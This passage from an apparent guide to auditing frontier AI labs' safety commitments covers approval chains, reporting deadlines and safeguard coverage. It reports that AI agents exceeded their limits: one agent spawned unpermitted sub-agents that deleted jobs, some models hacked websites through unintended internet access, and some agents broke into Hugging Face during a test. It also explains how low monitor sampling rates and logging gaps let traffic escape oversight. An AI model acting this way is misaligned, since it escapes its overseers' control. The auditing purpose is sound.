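| Criterion | Anthropic: CEO and RSO | Anthropic: board and Trust | OpenAI: CEO or designate | Google DeepMind: governance body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Both held their posts on the day | Each body decided under its own rules | The CEO decided, or had already designated the person who did | Google's internal rules gave this body the decision |
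| Timing | Before the plans that depend on the report went ahead | Before the company moved forward | Before release | Before outside release, and before high-risk internal use for some research capabilities |
| Documents | Risk Report, internal feedback, any outside feedback | Risk Report with the competitor analysis | SAG's recommendation and reasons, if it made one | Assessment of remaining risk, and the safety case for the most serious levels |
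| Dissent | Original comments in the package | Minutes | SAG's recorded reasoning | Minutes, if internal rules call for them |
| Delegation | No rule in the policy | No rule in the policy | Allowed | Depends on Google's internal rules |

Some of these criteria go further than the companies' promises. Anthropic promises to collect internal feedback and pass it on, and OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, but neither specifically promises to record dissent. At OpenAI, the chair makes any final decision the SAG needs, so the record could show one clear recommendation even if the group was evenly split. The auditor should report a failure to record dissent as a weakness in the control, and use the word "breach" only when a company fails to do something it promised.

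Delegation needs a similar distinction. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whether a deputy's signature counts as the RSO's, so the auditor should get a recorded interpretation before testing. OpenAI allows the CEO to designate someone, so she would ask for a designation that predates the decision and covers it. The framework's decision-making rules don't stop the CEO from designating an SAG member, who would then be deciding on their own group's advice.

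### How an approval fails with the signature on file

The simplest failure is late signing, where someone notices after the launch that the form is blank and the approver fills it in with a date before the launch. The auditor should compare the time recorded by the signing system, or by the email that carried the form, with the time the model became available. An emergency doesn't excuse a missing review at OpenAI, because the company's framework has a fast track that lets the SAG handle a report urgently.

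The approver may also have approved a different model from the one released, because developers often keep training a model after the safety team has tested it. DeepMind has the clearest rule on this. It checks for changes in capability when it finishes a round of post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour and skills, and reassesses the model if it has gained meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. When OpenAI adapts or compresses a model that fell short of the High threshold, it ordinarily requires nothing further unless it has reason to expect a significant jump in capability. At any of the companies, the auditor can compare the identifiers of the tested and released models. If they differ, she asks who decided that the difference didn't matter, and when.

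Missing attachments are harder to spot because the form often records only that the approver reviewed "the report and feedback". The auditor needs the package the approver received, since staff may have summarized the comments instead of attaching them, and objections are most likely to be lost in a summary. She should collect the original comments from the people who wrote them and check whether each one reached the approver. Access logs can show whether the approver opened a file, but not whether they read it.

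Approvals are most awkward to test when the company had already made the decision in practice, for example by promising customers a date or giving partners access before the approver saw anything. Anthropic's RSO has to review major contracts for consistency with the policy, so those contracts are a good place for the auditor to look. If a June contract promises a model by September and the RSO approved the release in late August, the auditor would want to know what would have happened if the RSO had refused. A launch date alone proves little, since every company plans ahead. Whether an approver has ever delayed or changed a release is better evidence. OpenAI wrote in November that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, so a refusal there is at least possible. If a company's approvers had never asked for a change, the auditor couldn't conclude that the approvals were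 a formality, but she would test them more closely.

### Board updates and the noncompliance channel

A notification has fewer elements to check than an approval. The auditor checks that the right person sent the right content to the right recipient on time. For a Risk Report, Anthropic must notify both the board and the Trust, so notifying just one of them only partly meets the requirement.

Anthropic's quarterly board updates on noncompliance reports must cover every report, substantiated or not. If nobody reported anything in a quarter, an auditor should still expect an update that says so, because otherwise she can't tell whether there were no reports or the update was missed. To check that the updates are complete, she has to start from the reports and trace each one to the board, since the updates alone won't show what was left out.

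The auditor needs to know where reports arrive. Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments describes three internal channels: an alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for violations of the RSP. An employee could easily describe a violation in the general forum. In March 2026 Anthropic posted a revised reporting policy that lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations, so somebody has to decide when an inquiry has become a report. The auditor would sample the forum posts and the inquiries, looking for anything that should have reached the board.

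Anthropic had published an earlier version of the reporting policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an analysis by a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, employees could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. NAVEX may hold a log of cases that the RSO's staff didn't compile, which would be useful to an auditor. Reports went to the RSO, who was then Jared Kaplan, and reports about the RSO went to Anthropic's President. Anthropic also committed to internal and external reviews of compliance with the policy, so an auditor can ask for the results.

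Version 3.4 requires that a board member receive any report about the RSO, which is stronger than the old rule that sent such reports to the President. But Anthropic doesn't promise to keep the RSO from seeing the report, and it doesn't require the board member to be independent of management. If the CEO sits on the board, sending the report to the CEO would satisfy the wording, even though the CEO approves Risk Reports jointly with the RSO.

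Someone also has to recognise that a report concerns the RSO. An employee who complains that a Risk Report went out without the internal feedback may not mention the RSO, who approved it. The auditor should ask who sorts incoming reports and whether that person works for the RSO. With the board's agreement, she can submit a dummy report about the RSO and see who receives it. If real reports exist, she can also ask for the routing records with the reporters' identities removed.

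In its framework, OpenAI refers employees to a separate policy on raising concerns and promises to track and investigate possible violations. It doesn't promise to update the board on them regularly.

### A hypothetical release

The company and the events in this example are invented. Harrow is an AI developer that has copied section 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP word for word and has a board and a trust of the same kind. It includes a new model in its Risk Report before releasing it. The report concludes that the model could significantly help people who want to make biological weapons, but that releasing it is acceptable because two competitors already sell models that help as much. The records show these events:

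- October 6: the safety team finishes its draft, and eleven colleagues send written comments.
- October 12: the team sends the CEO and the RSO the report and a two-page summary of the comments.
- October 14: the RSO signs.
- October 16: engineers finish another round of training and replace the model that the team tested.
- October 19: the CEO signs.
- October 20: Harrow releases the model.
- November 5: Harrow sends the board and the trust the decision, the report and the summary.

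The auditor asks for the signing system's log, the eleven original comments, and the messages used to send each package. She also asks for the identifiers of the tested and released models, the minutes of the board and the trust, and any note on how much the comparison with competitors mattered.

Both approvers held their posts and signed the same file before the release, so Harrow would pass a simple check for signatures. But it fails on the documents, because it had promised to send the feedback itself to the approvers, and then to the board and the trust, and it sent none of them the comments. Two of the eleven comments argued that the tests had understated how much the model helps, and the summary described them only as "some reviewers suggested further testing".

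The released model differed from the one in the report because it had received extra training. The team had repeated only two of its nine tests after that training, and nobody had recorded why two were enough. Harrow's policy has no rule on this, so the auditor reports a weakness and asks specialists whether the other seven tests could have come out differently. The notice to the board and the trust went out seventeen days after the CEO signed. Whether that was prompt depends on how Harrow and the auditor agreed to interpret "prompt" before testing.

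Her most serious finding is that nobody sought a required approval. Without the comparison, the report describes a model that could significantly help weapon-makers and gives no reason to release it. The comparison therefore played a major role, so the board and the trust both had to approve the report explicitly. Their minutes contain no such approval, and the package they received on November 5 only informed them of the decision. The RSO might answer that the model's benefits would have justified the release anyway. A note saying so from before October 20 would deserve real weight, but the argument would deserve much less if the RSO first made it after the auditor asked. Approval in November would not repair the breach, because the model had already been on sale for two weeks.

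## Testing deadlines and publication duties

To test a deadline, an auditor needs to know which event starts the clock, how to count the time, which act stops the clock, and whether anyone may extend the deadline. Companies often state little more than a number of days or months. The auditor has to fill in the rest, record that interpretation, and get management to agree to it before she looks at the dates, because afterwards everyone will know which interpretation produces a pass.

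The start date of a deadline is usually the hardest part to verify. An auditor can date a public release from evidence outside the company, but can date an internal decision only from records the company chose to make. She would normally exclude the day of the starting event, count months as calendar months, and settle on a time zone. A duty to publish is met when the public can open the document, which may be long after the company stopped gathering evidence for it. Anthropic (2025) closed the evidence for a pilot report on sabotage risk on August 20, 2025, and finalised the report 67 days later, on October 26. Its policy at the time set no limit on that gap.

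Anthropic's policy now sets several time limits for its reports and doesn't provide for extending any of them. A report published a week past its limit therefore counts as late even if the company had a good reason, which the auditor would record as the cause in her finding. The table lists the limits in version 3.4 of the policy.

| Duty | What starts the clock | Time allowed | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
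| Publish the next Risk Report | Publication of the previous one | Three to six months | Publishing the public version |
| Keep a Risk Report current | The report's coverage date | 30 days | Publishing the report |
| Analyse a new public model | Public deployment of a model that Anthropic determines is significantly more capable than those it has analysed | None stated | Publishing the analysis |
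| Analyse a risky internal model | Anthropic's determination that the clause applies | 30 days | Publishing the analysis |
| Tell the board and the Trust about an approved Risk Report | Approval by the CEO and the RSO | "Promptly" | Sharing the decision, report and internal feedback |
| Send a report out for external review | Submitting it to the board and the Trust | One week | Sharing it with a reviewer |

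The auditor should also check who is responsible for each duty, as the example of external review shows. Anthropic promises to ask reviewers for public comments within 30 days, but it doesn't promise that they will deliver them. METR's review of the August Risk Report came out in November. Even if that review had fallen under the policy's formal procedure, Anthropic would have kept its promise as long as it had asked for comments in time.

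### Counting the days for the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's policy allows a Risk Report to have a coverage date "no more than 30 days prior to" publication. The company published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, with a coverage date of July 15, exactly 30 days earlier, so the report only just met the limit. An auditor who counted July 15 as the first day would get 31 and call the report late, but the policy's wording favours the 30-day count.

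The release left no margin before the deadline, so the publication date needs good evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives it as August 14. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported the release as that day's news in a story stamped 19:31 Eastern time, when it was still August 14 in both San Francisco (16:31) and Coordinated Universal Time (23:31). If Anthropic had published an hour after that timestamp, the result would have depended on the time zone. An internal auditor could confirm the date from the publishing system's log.

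The requirement on the interval since the previous report is easier to meet but harder to check, because the cover of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of the series, gives only "February 2026" as its date. If Anthropic had published it on February 1, the second report would have been due by August 1 and would have been 13 days late. But the first report says it was published under version 3 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, and version 3.0 refers to the report as already existing, so the most likely date is February 24. From then to August 14 is 171 days, which is ten days before the six-month limit of August 24. Even a publication date of February 28 would give 167 days, still well over three months. The next report is due between November 14, 2026 and February 14, 2027.

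The three-month minimum also needs interpretation. Read literally, it means that a report published after ten weeks would break the policy, although nobody is likely to object to hearing about risks early. The auditor could agree with management that only the upper limit binds.

Passing the 30-day test doesn't mean the report was complete on the day it came out. According to the commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the coverage date fell before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Version 3.4 left that model out of the report's scope, although the previous version would have included it. Anthropic would have owed a separate analysis of Opus 5 only if it determined that the model was significantly more capable than every model whose risks it had already analysed publicly.

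Anthropic can still choose to include later events. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's report discussed tests the UK AI Security Institute ran on July 25–28, and that these were the main reason for a higher misalignment rating. The policy allows this but doesn't guarantee that newer information will be complete, so the auditor can't fault the report for mentioning one late event and omitting another.

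### Clocks that the company starts itself

The 30-day deadline for internal models runs from the day Anthropic determines that a model's risks go significantly beyond those the company has publicly analysed, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. A company with this rule could use a model for three months, make the determination on day 90, publish on day 120, and meet the deadline. If it never made the determination, the 30 days would never start.

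Version 3.0 partly solved this problem. Its scope included any internal model that Anthropic was deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and the 30-day clause referred to that rule. An auditor could have used usage logs to show when such research began and asked why no determination followed. Version 3.4 still uses the rule to decide which models a Risk Report must cover, but the 30-day clause now has its own test, so the rule no longer clearly applies to it.

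If the company has no dated record of a determination, the auditor has to work from indirect evidence:

- the messages in which the evaluation team sent its results to the RSO
- the creation date of the first draft of the analysis
- notes from Anthropic's regular briefings to the Trust on model training and capability tests
- special restrictions on the model, and the reasons staff gave for them.

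None of these proves that anyone had made the determination, since a careful team may start drafting before it knows whether the company must produce an analysis. But they can show when the decision-makers had the information they later relied on.

Suppose Harrow, the invented company with Anthropic's rules, starts using a model internally on March 2. On March 11 the head of safety writes to the RSO that the model is well beyond anything Harrow has published on. The RSO makes the determination on April 6, and Harrow publishes its analysis on April 30, 24 days after the determination but 50 days after the message. The auditor would ask what the RSO learned between March 11 and April 6. New test results would explain the delay. If there were none, the auditor couldn't report a missed deadline on the plain wording, but she should report that the control lets the RSO postpone the deadline by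 postponing the decision. Harrow could fix this by requiring a written determination, positive or negative, before internal use begins. A written negative determination would also give the auditor something to test.

The same question applies to a real model, Model 2, which Anthropic revealed in the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that the model is unreleased, that Anthropic uses it only internally, and that the company considers it somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. If Anthropic had determined by July 14 that Model 2 met the test in the 30-day clause, the analysis was due before August 14 and the report was late. The report was on time if Anthropic made that determination later. Anthropic may also have decided that the clause didn't apply and included the model voluntarily.

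### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, readers of Anthropic's policy argued that the company had already missed one of these deadlines, and possibly two. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic decided against general release and instead gave selected organisations access for defensive security work through Project Glasswing.

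Version 3.0 was in force from February 24 to April 1, so it governs what happened in March. Under Section 3.1, when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a model that it determined was significantly more capable than any in its latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the report's analysis. It also had to publish such a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model was in scope, meaning it could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

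Anthropic published its discussion on April 7, in the model's *System Card* (2026) and a separate alignment risk update. But some outside organisations already had access by then. The update mentioned an earlier release to a small set of external customers through a research programme, and the Glasswing announcement included testimonials from launch partners who had apparently been using the model for weeks.

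Anthropic's own system card supports an argument that the discussion was late. In the section on decisions under the RSP, Anthropic wrote that it "must" publish a discussion if it releases a significantly more capable model, and then gave one. Only selected organisations were getting the model, so Anthropic seems to have treated limited outside access as enough to trigger the duty. The launch partners had the same kind of access earlier, so on this reading the discussion was due when they got that access. Anthropic could answer that only the later expansion to about 40 more organisations counted as public deployment, but nothing in the policy supports drawing the line there.

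The best defence is that "publicly deploy" ordinarily means that members of the public can use the model. On that reading, Anthropic owed no discussion and published one voluntarily. The system card gives this some support, since Anthropic wrote there that it considered it important to document the model "despite the lack of general access". The sentence with "must" could be left over from when the company planned a general release. But the policy would then not cover a model available to dozens of outside organisations, including firms that maintain software on which much of the internet depends. Some critics rejected this defence anyway, and thought that a company that dislikes being held to commitments it didn't intend should write clearer ones.

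Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly. It could defend the view that both releases triggered the duty or the view that neither did, but it would be hardest to defend the view that only the April 7 release did. An auditor inside the company could learn more from each partner's access logs and from any note the RSO made on the question at the time. If the RSO had recorded in March that partner access was not public deployment, the auditor would have an interpretation from the time to assess. If nobody had considered the question until critics raised it, the auditor should report that the company had no way of knowing whether it was meeting its deadline.

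The claim about the 30-day clock is weaker. Anthropic made an early version of the model available internally on February 24, 42 days before it published the discussion on April 7. But the clock started when Anthropic determined that the model was in scope, so publication was late only if it made that determination between February 24 and March 7. Before the internal release, Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review, the first time it had done so before widespread internal use. The review is good evidence of concern, but concern falls short of a determination that the model poses significant additional risk.

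It isn't clear that Mythos Preview was in scope. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". That risk would not qualify if "significant risks" meant risks that are large in absolute terms, but it might if the phrase meant a marked increase over the risk from the public models.

Later versions resolved some of these ambiguities. Anthropic's version 3.1, which took effect five days before the Mythos Preview announcement, compared internal models with those in a prior Risk Report instead of with its public models. This made little difference to Mythos Preview, because the February report had concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which was also public. Anthropic revised the clauses again in May. Under the current version, 3.3, an internal model triggers the duty if its risks could "significantly exceed" those already analysed, so the comparison is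 now clearly relative. The clause is also narrower, covering only misalignment and automated research, whereas version 3.0 included chemical and biological weapons. The baseline now includes any model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in a system card or other public document, so each new publication makes the duty less likely to arise again.

Section 3.1 still doesn't define public deployment or set a deadline for making a determination, so the same dispute could happen again with the next model that Anthropic gives only to partners.

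### Late and missing cards at Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI faced similar complaints in the spring of 2025. Both had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would publish safety reports for significant new public releases, but the pledge set no deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it experimental, and within days anyone could use it free of charge. Google had not published a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A Google product head told TechCrunch in early April that the company planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and a longer technical report in June.

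Google's reply concerned when the publication period began. If an experimental release doesn't count as a public release, the mid-April card was early. It seems more reasonable to count from March 25, since the experimental label didn't limit who could use the model. The auditor would also have to decide which document fulfilled the publication duty, because a short card and a full technical report give readers very different amounts of evidence. She should compare the mid-April card with what Google had promised to include, rather than accept any document with the right title.

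OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate card. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had a duty to publish one, not whether it was late. The reply has some merit because GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model at the time, but OpenAI's position would have been stronger if it had published its rule for exempting models before the release.

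### When a company may move the deadline

Companies sometimes respond to a missed deadline by changing it. Anthropic did so in October 2024, after its evaluations ran three days past the three-month interval. It judged that the delay posed minimal risk and said it had allowed its teams to improve their elicitation, the techniques they use to get a model to show its full ability. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months and clarified how to measure it.

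A three-day delay doesn't justify three extra months, since a short grace period would have covered it. Anthropic's better argument was that a three-month cycle had pushed teams towards frequent testing at the expense of thorough testing and better methods. That would hold even if nobody had been late. An auditor could later compare evaluations done under the longer interval with earlier ones to see whether they were more thorough or the company had only gained time.

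Changing a deadline can be a fair remedy if the company first reports the miss against the old rule, as Anthropic did, and applies the new rule only to later events. Someone other than the people who missed the deadline should also have to approve the change. At Anthropic, the auditor can check whether the board and the Trust knew about the miss when they considered the new text. Mowshowitz accepts that a company must sometimes loosen its rules, because otherwise it would not dare to write strict ones. But he argues that the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when an event is pending, and that companies should be willing to make real sacrifices to keep a commitment they have come to think unwise.

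The 30-day allowance for Risk Reports is a good test of that view. Anthropic introduced it on July 8, a week before the August report's coverage date and 37 days before publication. It explained that Risk Reports should be more thorough than system cards, and that the allowance would avoid having to add very recent developments at short notice. This is sensible for a 186-page document, and Anthropic announced the change before relying on it. But the first report to benefit was already close to its deadline, and the allowance left a new model outside the report's scope. The auditor should check whether the proposal for the change mentioned Opus 5, and whether the company could have covered that model by August 24, when the six months ran out.

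Anthropic has also extended a deadline before it passed. On May 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) moved the target for the first phase of its experimental security projects from May 15 to September 30, because it wanted to put the resources into a broader security goal first. The target was only a goal, but Anthropic says in the RSP that it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it, so an auditor can test the extension against that statement. If staffing records show that people had moved to the other goal, the explanation holds up. If the work was already too far behind to finish by May 15, the auditor would need to ask whether Anthropic changed its priorities before or after the team realised that.

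## Testing safeguard conditions

A safeguard condition is a promise that certain protections will be in place before people use a model, or for as long as they use it. A company meets a reporting deadline once, but it can break a safeguard condition on any day, in any system that gives access to the model. An auditor can split such a condition into four questions and look for separate evidence on each.

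| Question | Evidence that answers it | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessment.** Did the company check whether the model had reached the capability threshold? | Dated determination, test results, identifier of the tested model, wording of the threshold on that date | Staff test a weaker version than the one people use |
| **Definition.** Had the company written down which safeguard it required? | A specification, with a standard to meet, approved before use began | The team describes what it has built and calls that the requirement |
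| **Coverage.** Did the safeguard run everywhere that people or programs could reach the model? | Inventory of routes, request counts from the servers, the safeguard's own logs, approved exemptions | Traffic from a tool that nobody considered risky skips the safeguard |
| **Effectiveness.** Did the safeguard work to the stated standard? | Results of attack tests on the configuration in actual use | Staff test only the attacks they built the safeguard to stop |

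The wording of a threshold can determine the result of an assessment before any testing starts. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. In May 2026, with version 3.3 of its policy, Anthropic narrowed the threshold to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, according to The Next Web, it reported that its models may give relevant groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the models would appear to have crossed the threshold, which would have required Anthropic to extend its protections to a wider set of uses.

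Anthropic said the change was meant to track the threat it worries about more closely. Mowshowitz accepts that the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but is uneasy about considering only that one. An auditor would ask, without having to settle this disagreement, whether anyone at Anthropic had concluded before May 26 that a model met the old threshold, because the protections would have been due from the day of that conclusion.

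### Comparing today's classifiers with the first ones

Companies usually promise safeguards that are "adequate" or "appropriate", which leaves an auditor with nothing to measure against. Anthropic makes a more testable promise, to keep its chemical and biological classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". An auditor can check whether the current classifiers are weaker than the initial ones without having to decide how much protection is enough.

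Before testing, the auditor and the company have to agree on what they are comparing. "Initial" could mean the classifiers Anthropic first deployed in May 2025 or an earlier research version. The deployed version is the more natural choice, and deployment records should identify it. Anthropic would also need a working copy. It may have kept one, since its 2026 automated red-teaming comparison covered three generations of classifier.

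They then have to fix three things: the test set, the attack effort and the measure.

The **test set** is the collection of harmful requests that the testers try to get answered. Both classifiers have to be tested on the same set, and the team that trains the new one must not have seen it, because a classifier trained on those requests would look stronger than it is.

The **attack effort** covers who attacks, for how long, and with what tools and knowledge. A company shouldn't simply compare this year's test results with those from 2025, because attackers have improved since then. For example, Anthropic's own automated system beat the best human submissions. If paid volunteers failed to break the first classifier in 2025 and an automated system breaks the current one in 2026, the auditor can't tell whether the classifier got worse or the attacker got better. The same attackers should spend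 the same time on both classifiers in the same period.

The **measure** determines what counts as a worse result. Testers could measure the share of attempts that get through, the hours before the first success, or whether they can find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many different questions. The choice matters because a classifier that stops 99% of attempts may still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak, which is what a determined attacker cares about most. Anthropic's February Risk Report has a separate heading for the availability and repair of "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which makes them a good candidate for the main measure.

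An example shows why the company should also agree on how to treat doubtful results. Suppose Harrow, the invented company, makes the same promise as Anthropic. Its testers draw attack attempts at random from one pool and run 400 against each classifier. The old classifier lets 12 through (3%) and the new one 18 (4.5%). With samples this small, the 95% range for the true difference runs from about 1 percentage point in the new classifier's favor to about 4 points against it. Harrow could truthfully report that the test found no significant difference, but the test would not show that the new classifier is at least as robust.

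To show that, Harrow must rule out any drop larger than a margin agreed beforehand. If the margin is 1 point and both classifiers really let 3% through, the testers need roughly 3,600 attempts on each for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger drop at the usual 5% error rate. Without an agreed margin, a company could keep its promise by testing too little to detect a problem.

Anthropic also says it "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time", which could mean that each generation must match the one before it, not just the first. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on a public model this year. Those safeguards may still pass comfortably if the comparison is always with the first generation, but they may not if each generation has to match the last. The auditor needs a recorded interpretation, and comparing with the first generation seems fairer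 because that is the only baseline Anthropic names.

The main weakness of any comparator is that it sets a relative standard. If attackers become equally good at defeating both classifiers, the new one is still as robust as the old one, so Anthropic would keep its promise even though the protection had weakened. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it will keep meeting the tougher standard it recommends to the industry, though it says it expects to. That standard calls for a strong case that people can't reliably and sustainably get around the protections.

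### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic's promise also doesn't specify where the classifiers have to run, which turned out to matter more than how robust they were. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that a large body of traffic had never gone through them. According to The Next Web, which quotes the report, Anthropic first deployed models with the classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers blocked nothing on its human feedback platforms until April 2026. On these platforms, contractors talk to models and rate their answers to help train them.

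About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the least skilled weapon-makers it worries about. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, and Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got hired, for instance as a red-teamer.

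A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off logging of what the classifiers would have caught, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer.

Neither The Next Web nor rud.is reports how Anthropic discovered the gap. The gap closed in the same month that an outside tip led Anthropic to a separate breach on the same platforms. The tip may have prompted a wider check, but this is a guess. An auditor would want to know, because the company needs to run its control more often if a routine control found the gap, and has no such control if someone found it by chance.

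Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read what the contractors had typed and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same infrastructure. Red-teaming exercises had produced 378 of the remaining 440. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had either harmless or harmful purposes.

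The results for the 62 are reassuring, but those for the 378 are less so. Anthropic itself named a red-teaming job as a way for a malicious person to get access, and requests for dangerous information look normal in that job. Staff read about 8% of the 378 transcripts. Finding nothing concerning in a random sample of 30 is still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about 35 concerning transcripts among the 378. Reading the other 348 would take a few people a few days. An auditor should also compare the number of exchanges that Sonnet 5 read with the 133 million, because rud.is describes the review as covering "retained" transcripts, and some may no longer exist.

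Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and, it argued, serious help with a weapon takes repeated work over weeks. That is plausible, but 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of 2,660 each, enough for someone to spread a long project over many short conversations. Anthropic itself argues for keeping customer data for 30 days on the grounds that a harmful campaign may not contain a single request that looks harmful by itself. So the auditor would ask whether the reviewers grouped the transcripts by contractor or read them one at a time.

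The disclosure changed Anthropic's rating. In February it had published a rating of "very low" for the risk from weapons that people already know how to make. It now says the risk at that time was "low", because the February report had left out the human feedback platforms. It also thinks the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Judging whether "low" is right requires assessing the risk itself, but the auditor can at least confirm that Anthropic corrected a published rating when it learned that the facts behind it were wrong.

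It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke its policy. Version 2.2 was in force for most of the gap. Since version 2.0, Anthropic had allowed lighter protections for internal use and for "sufficiently trusted users", with access controls and monitoring in place of safeguards that had passed intensive red-teaming. Anthropic could argue that contractors belonged in that group, but the argument would be weak because its own report describes poor vetting, and the flag had turned off the monitoring too. The auditor should check the full text of version 2.2 and ask whether anyone decided at the time that contractors were trusted users. If nobody did, Anthropic would be using the lighter rule to justify the gap after the fact.

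Anthropic published the disclosure about four months after closing the gap. Its policy allows this delay because Anthropic can generally report deviations in the next Risk Report. If anyone reported the matter as noncompliance and Anthropic substantiated the report, the board should have heard much sooner, so the auditor would look for a notice to the board from April or May.

### Matching the routes to the safeguards

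An auditor could have found this gap with a reconciliation, as when accountants compare a firm's cash book with its bank statement. The method works because different systems produce the two records. For a classifier, the servers that run the model keep one record and the classifier keeps the other.

1. From the server logs, the auditor lists every service and account that sent requests to the model during the period, and counts the requests from each.
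2. From the classifier's logs, she counts the requests it screened from each of the same services and accounts.
3. She lists every difference and asks for the approved exemption that explains it.
4. For each route, she has the safety team send a harmless test message that they have set the classifier to flag, and checks that the flag arrives.

For the human feedback platforms, the server logs would have shown an average of roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, and the classifier's log none. Comparing the logs for a single day, at any time in the eleven months, would have revealed the discrepancy.

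An auditor has to count the requests that the classifier screened, not just the ones it flagged, because no flags from 50,000 contractors could mean either that they all behaved well or that the classifier was off. She should also compile her own list of access routes instead of taking the safety team's. Anthropic's February report omitted the human feedback platforms, so an auditor who used it as her list would have missed them too.

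Some differences will be legitimate. Under version 3.4, trusted users can be exempt from the classifiers, subject to access controls. For each exemption, the auditor checks who approved it, why, and whether the reason still holds. She would have found the flag at Anthropic proper for the staff it was meant for, but it also wrongly applied to the vendors.

Starting from the server logs also helps find routes that nobody approved. A list of authorised routes would omit them, but the servers still have to handle their requests. In the other breach on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program call the models directly, and reached models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about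 it.

The method fails when neither system keeps a record, because two empty logs match. Anthropic's August report describes an employee whose AI use nobody logged, according to rud.is. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and Anthropic learned of them only when one deleted a large number of jobs. The auditor therefore needs a source that doesn't depend on logging, such as the computing time each team used, and should follow up any use of the model that no request accounts for.

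Sometimes a safeguard covers a route but checks only part of its traffic. In the August report, Anthropic listed the sampling rates of its monitors for bad behaviour by its models inside the company. One monitor checks 25% of the consequential actions that models take through the common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal tool-use traffic. At 0.2%, random sampling has about a 10% chance of including at least one request from a harmful series of 50.

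An auditor can still use these rates. She can compare them with the monitor's logs, and Anthropic has promised to keep to the rates it publishes in a Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, Anthropic wrote that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, so she would expect higher rates in the next report.

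Isolation is also a safeguard, and it can have the same kind of gap. Mowshowitz points out that during one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and in three cases hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

The events at OpenAI began when agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If so, the safeguards were good enough but weren't running where the test took place, which is the same failure as on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

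Meanwhile, OpenAI was developing GPT-6 Astra. It had treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time in February 2026, which called for safeguards before release. The Critical level calls for them during development too, and a model reaches it in cybersecurity by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity, and build working attacks on them, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
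- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It made the determination on September 1 and released the model two days later.

The evidence for the determination is strong. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts then watched it break out of a well-protected browser and gain full control of an operating system. OpenAI was right to report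 the benchmark results under the looser settings it gives approved security testers, because tests behind the public safeguards would have understated what the model can do.

An auditor could check all of this against the test records, and would also ask what "many" systems means, since OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. The ambiguity did no harm here because OpenAI chose the stricter classification, but someone could use it to avoid that classification for a future model.

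**Definition.** OpenAI had little in writing to start from. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, describes the framework as vague about how much assurance OpenAI required and says the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August, while assessing Astra.

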